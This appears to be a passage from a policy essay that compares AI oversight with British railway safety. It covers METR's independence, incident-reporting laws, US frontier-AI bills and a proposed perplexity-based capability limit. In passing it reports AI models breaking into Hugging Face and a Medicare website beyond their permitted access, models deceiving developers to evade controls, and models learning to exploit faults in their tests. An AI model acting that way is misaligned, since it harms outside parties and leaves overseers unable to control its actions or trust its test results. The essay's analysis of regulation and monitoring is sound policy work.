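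Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

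Gyges wrote this in September, before METR's two November reports. Those reports show that METR will criticise Anthropic publicly, but METR didn't call for Anthropic to stop anything in either of them, so they don't resolve the point about authority. Two and a half people is also very few compared with Britain's railway inspectorate, which had about 70 staff in 1994 for an industry whose dangers it had studied for more than a century.

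### Who has to report an incident

The EU and California already require developers to report some incidents, and New York is due to do the same from 1 January 2027. The details below come from the EU's AI Act and code of practice, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act.

| | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
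| EU | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the code gives 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
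| New York | Large frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after deciding that an incident has occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

OpenAI waited 29 days before telling Services Australia about the Medicare breach. A 15-day deadline would have cut that wait by two weeks, and a 72-hour deadline by 26 days, but neither would have made OpenAI notice the breach sooner. The American laws also require reports to state officials, so a company could meet the deadline without telling the agency whose website its model had entered.

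California's law probably would not have covered the breach. A developer's loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No harm threshold applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's code is broader and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model.

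A high reporting threshold spares officials many trivial reports, but it misses most of the events that precede serious accidents. Rail investigators can look into near misses, whereas an office that counted only deaths would not have recorded the eight earlier overruns at the Ladbroke Grove signal. California does have another source of information, because large developers must regularly send summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

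The fines are also small. California applies its heavier duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of revenue. A fine was only a small part of what a railway crash cost, and the same is true of an AI incident. But a company that successfully conceals an incident also avoids the other costs, so the fine has to provide more of the deterrence.

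No AI body combines the powers of Britain's rail accident investigators. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and examine a model, but it can also fine the company, so the company's engineers have the same reason to be guarded as railway workers once had with the HSE. The Office has no general duty to publish an account of what went wrong. California's emergency office will publish anonymous annual summaries rather than investigations. METR and Transluce can publish findings without assigning legal blame, but only on the evidence a company lets them see.

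America's NTSB comes closest to an accident investigator for AI, as its report on the Uber self-driving crash showed. It can compel evidence and publishes a probable cause, but it covers only transport. Setting up a similar body for AI would be harder than it was for railways, because a break-in by an AI agent may also be a crime, with victims and records in several countries. An investigator would need an agreement with prosecutors about what engineers can say in confidence, and a way to get evidence from abroad.

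### Who could stop a release

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress that would give the federal government power over frontier models, the most capable AI models. None of the three is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
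|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block a dangerous model, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before a model's release | Government safety standards, and power to block a release |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | The government could cap the growth of capabilities or of the resources behind them |

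The MONITOR Act most resembles the HSE's approval of safety cases, because a company would have to persuade someone with the power to refuse. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. But it would require approval only before release, which would have been too late to stop the models that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use as well. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against others, as happened to Hugging Face and Services Australia.

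Two of the proposals rely on verification organisations, so it matters who chooses and pays them. Suppliers of new British trains appointed their own certifiers, and Kemp thought they just ticked boxes. The White House has already given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, which raises the same question of who should choose and pay them.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If METR's central estimate held and applied across the industry, AI would advance as much in those 18 months as it would have in about three years at the earlier rate. A standard written at the start could be badly out of date by the time anyone had to meet it. Only one Republican backs the draft, and neither of the other bills has a Republican sponsor.

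Britain has considerable expertise in testing AI but little power to use it. The AI Security Institute found serious weaknesses in several models, yet developers can refuse it access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1. British inspectors can stop a train, but without an AI bill they cannot stop the release of a model. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

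### A speed limit for AI

The railway never really solved speed pressure. Delay payments continued after the crashes. TPWS worked by making one shortcut impossible for everyone. A similar measure for AI would have to bind all the leading developers, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. This is close to a safety case, but it would be an agreement among companies, and someone would need to check that they kept to it. Amodei has called resident evaluators the key step in making such commitments verifiable.

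It also needs a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next piece of text probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ over a passage, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a model assigns three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing between four equally likely words each time. A better predictor has a lower score. Perplexity takes little computation and falls fairly smoothly as models improve, and unlike an exam, it doesn't run out of questions. Companies can compare scores if they use the same text and adjust for differences in how their models divide it up.

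Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity does not capture much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The first and third objections are connected. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or running a long task without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its models this way without breaking the agreement. That might even be worse for safety, since reinforcement learning also teaches models to exploit faults in their tests.

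Perplexity would also be easy to game. A model that gives the right word a probability of 0.9 every time has a perplexity of 1.11. Its developer could adjust the output to lower the reported probability to 0.5, which would raise the perplexity to 2 even though the model still picks the right word. An evaluator with access to the original model could catch this particular trick, but one who sees only the published scores could not.

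Winsor's punctuality target had a similar weakness, because Railtrack could meet it by putting off rail grinding. A limit on AI would be harder to evade if it combined several measures, including performance on long practical tasks and the computing power used in training, and if evaluators could change the tests without warning. The SAFE AI Act would allow limits on capabilities and on the inputs to development. But each added measure gives companies more to dispute, and an agreement has to be simple enough for rivals to sign.

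### What a deployer needs

Few deployers can train a model or judge one in general, and they don't need to. Railtrack had to know whether a particular rail was safe for its trains, and the housing association in Dublin has to know whether its chatbot is safe for its tenants. It would need:

- someone who understands both the repairs service and the chatbot well enough to write tests, and who can run them on the real diary;
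- a contract that gives it the product company's test results, notice of any change to the model or instructions, and a named person to tell about faults;
- logs that staff can retrieve, with time set aside to read them;
- another way for tenants to report repairs, so that it can switch the chatbot off the same day.

Reading a random sample of logs helps staff find common faults. If staff read 300 conversations and find no dangerous reply, they can be about 95% sure that fewer than 1% of conversations contain one. But only one tenant in several thousand may report a smell of gas, so 300 conversations may not include any. Staff therefore have to write tests for rare emergencies, and repeat them whenever the developer updates the model or the product company changes an instruction.

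GDS does much of this for GOV.UK Chat. A small landlord can't hire the same team, but twenty landlords that use the same product could share one tester and a common set of emergency questions. As with East Anglia's track contract, a knowledgeable buyer may get good results without bringing everything in-house. But a small customer can't make a leading developer reveal much, so some of this information would have to come through regulation or through buyers who negotiate together.

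### Objections to a stronger regulator

Many people doubt that governments know enough to judge frontier AI, and the quality manager who knew nothing about railway engineering is a good example of the problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that even an expert auditor has to rely on judgement that others can't easily examine, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. This differs from rail inspection, where an inspector could compare a crack with a standard.

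Hiring can solve part of this. The UK institute and METR show that people with the right skills will work outside the developers, although both compete with those companies for staff. Cotra's point is harder to answer. It suggests that a regulator should start by demanding evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, so that other researchers can debate it and develop better methods. Anthropic's redactions make that harder. In the meantime, a regulator can still do simpler checks well, such as whether a company's monitors cover every test or whether it reported a break-in on time.

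A mistake by a single powerful regulator could also affect the whole industry. If every developer has to pass the same flawed test, they will all miss the same problems, and companies may train their models to pass it. A government could also misuse a power to halt models, for instance to punish a company that had displeased it. When the US government barred foreign users from two Anthropic models in June, those users had no say in the decision.

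Britain's railway is a partial answer, because no single body ever held all these powers. Separate organisations set standards, enforce the law and investigate accidents, and Network Rail could appeal against an enforcement notice after Grayrigg. AI regulation could work the same way, with evaluators who don't decide on releases, investigators who can criticise the regulator, and a quick route to a court. These checks would slow decisions, so an emergency power to halt a model would still be necessary, but each order could expire by law unless a court renewed it.

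Rules can also protect the largest companies from competition. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a firm that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $100 million. The usual answer is to make duties depend on size. The original FRONTIER Act of July placed its main requirements on the largest developers and most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). California's law also has a revenue threshold.

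Revenue thresholds help small firms, but not a company that is about to cross one, and they exempt a small developer even if its model is dangerous. Model capability would be a better basis for the duties that concern catastrophe, if regulators had a working measure of it. Until they do, oversight may have to give large companies some advantage. The train protection regulations also imposed a cost on every operator, including some that would have preferred to spend the money elsewhere.

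The hardest objection is that AI crosses borders. Every train in Britain has to run on British track, whereas a model can run on servers in another country, and anyone can copy a model once its developer has released the weights. Australia's prime minister could rebuke OpenAI but had no inspector inside the company. Strict national rules might also lead a developer to withhold its best models from the country or to move abroad.

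A government still has some hold over a foreign company that wants to sell in its country. The EU's rules apply to American and Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe, and a company is less likely to give up a market that large than one the size of Ireland's. Governments can also set conditions for the models their own departments buy. These measures would not control what a developer does with a model it keeps on its own servers in California, where the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins began. To control that, other countries depend on American law or on an agreement that the United States and China would both accept.
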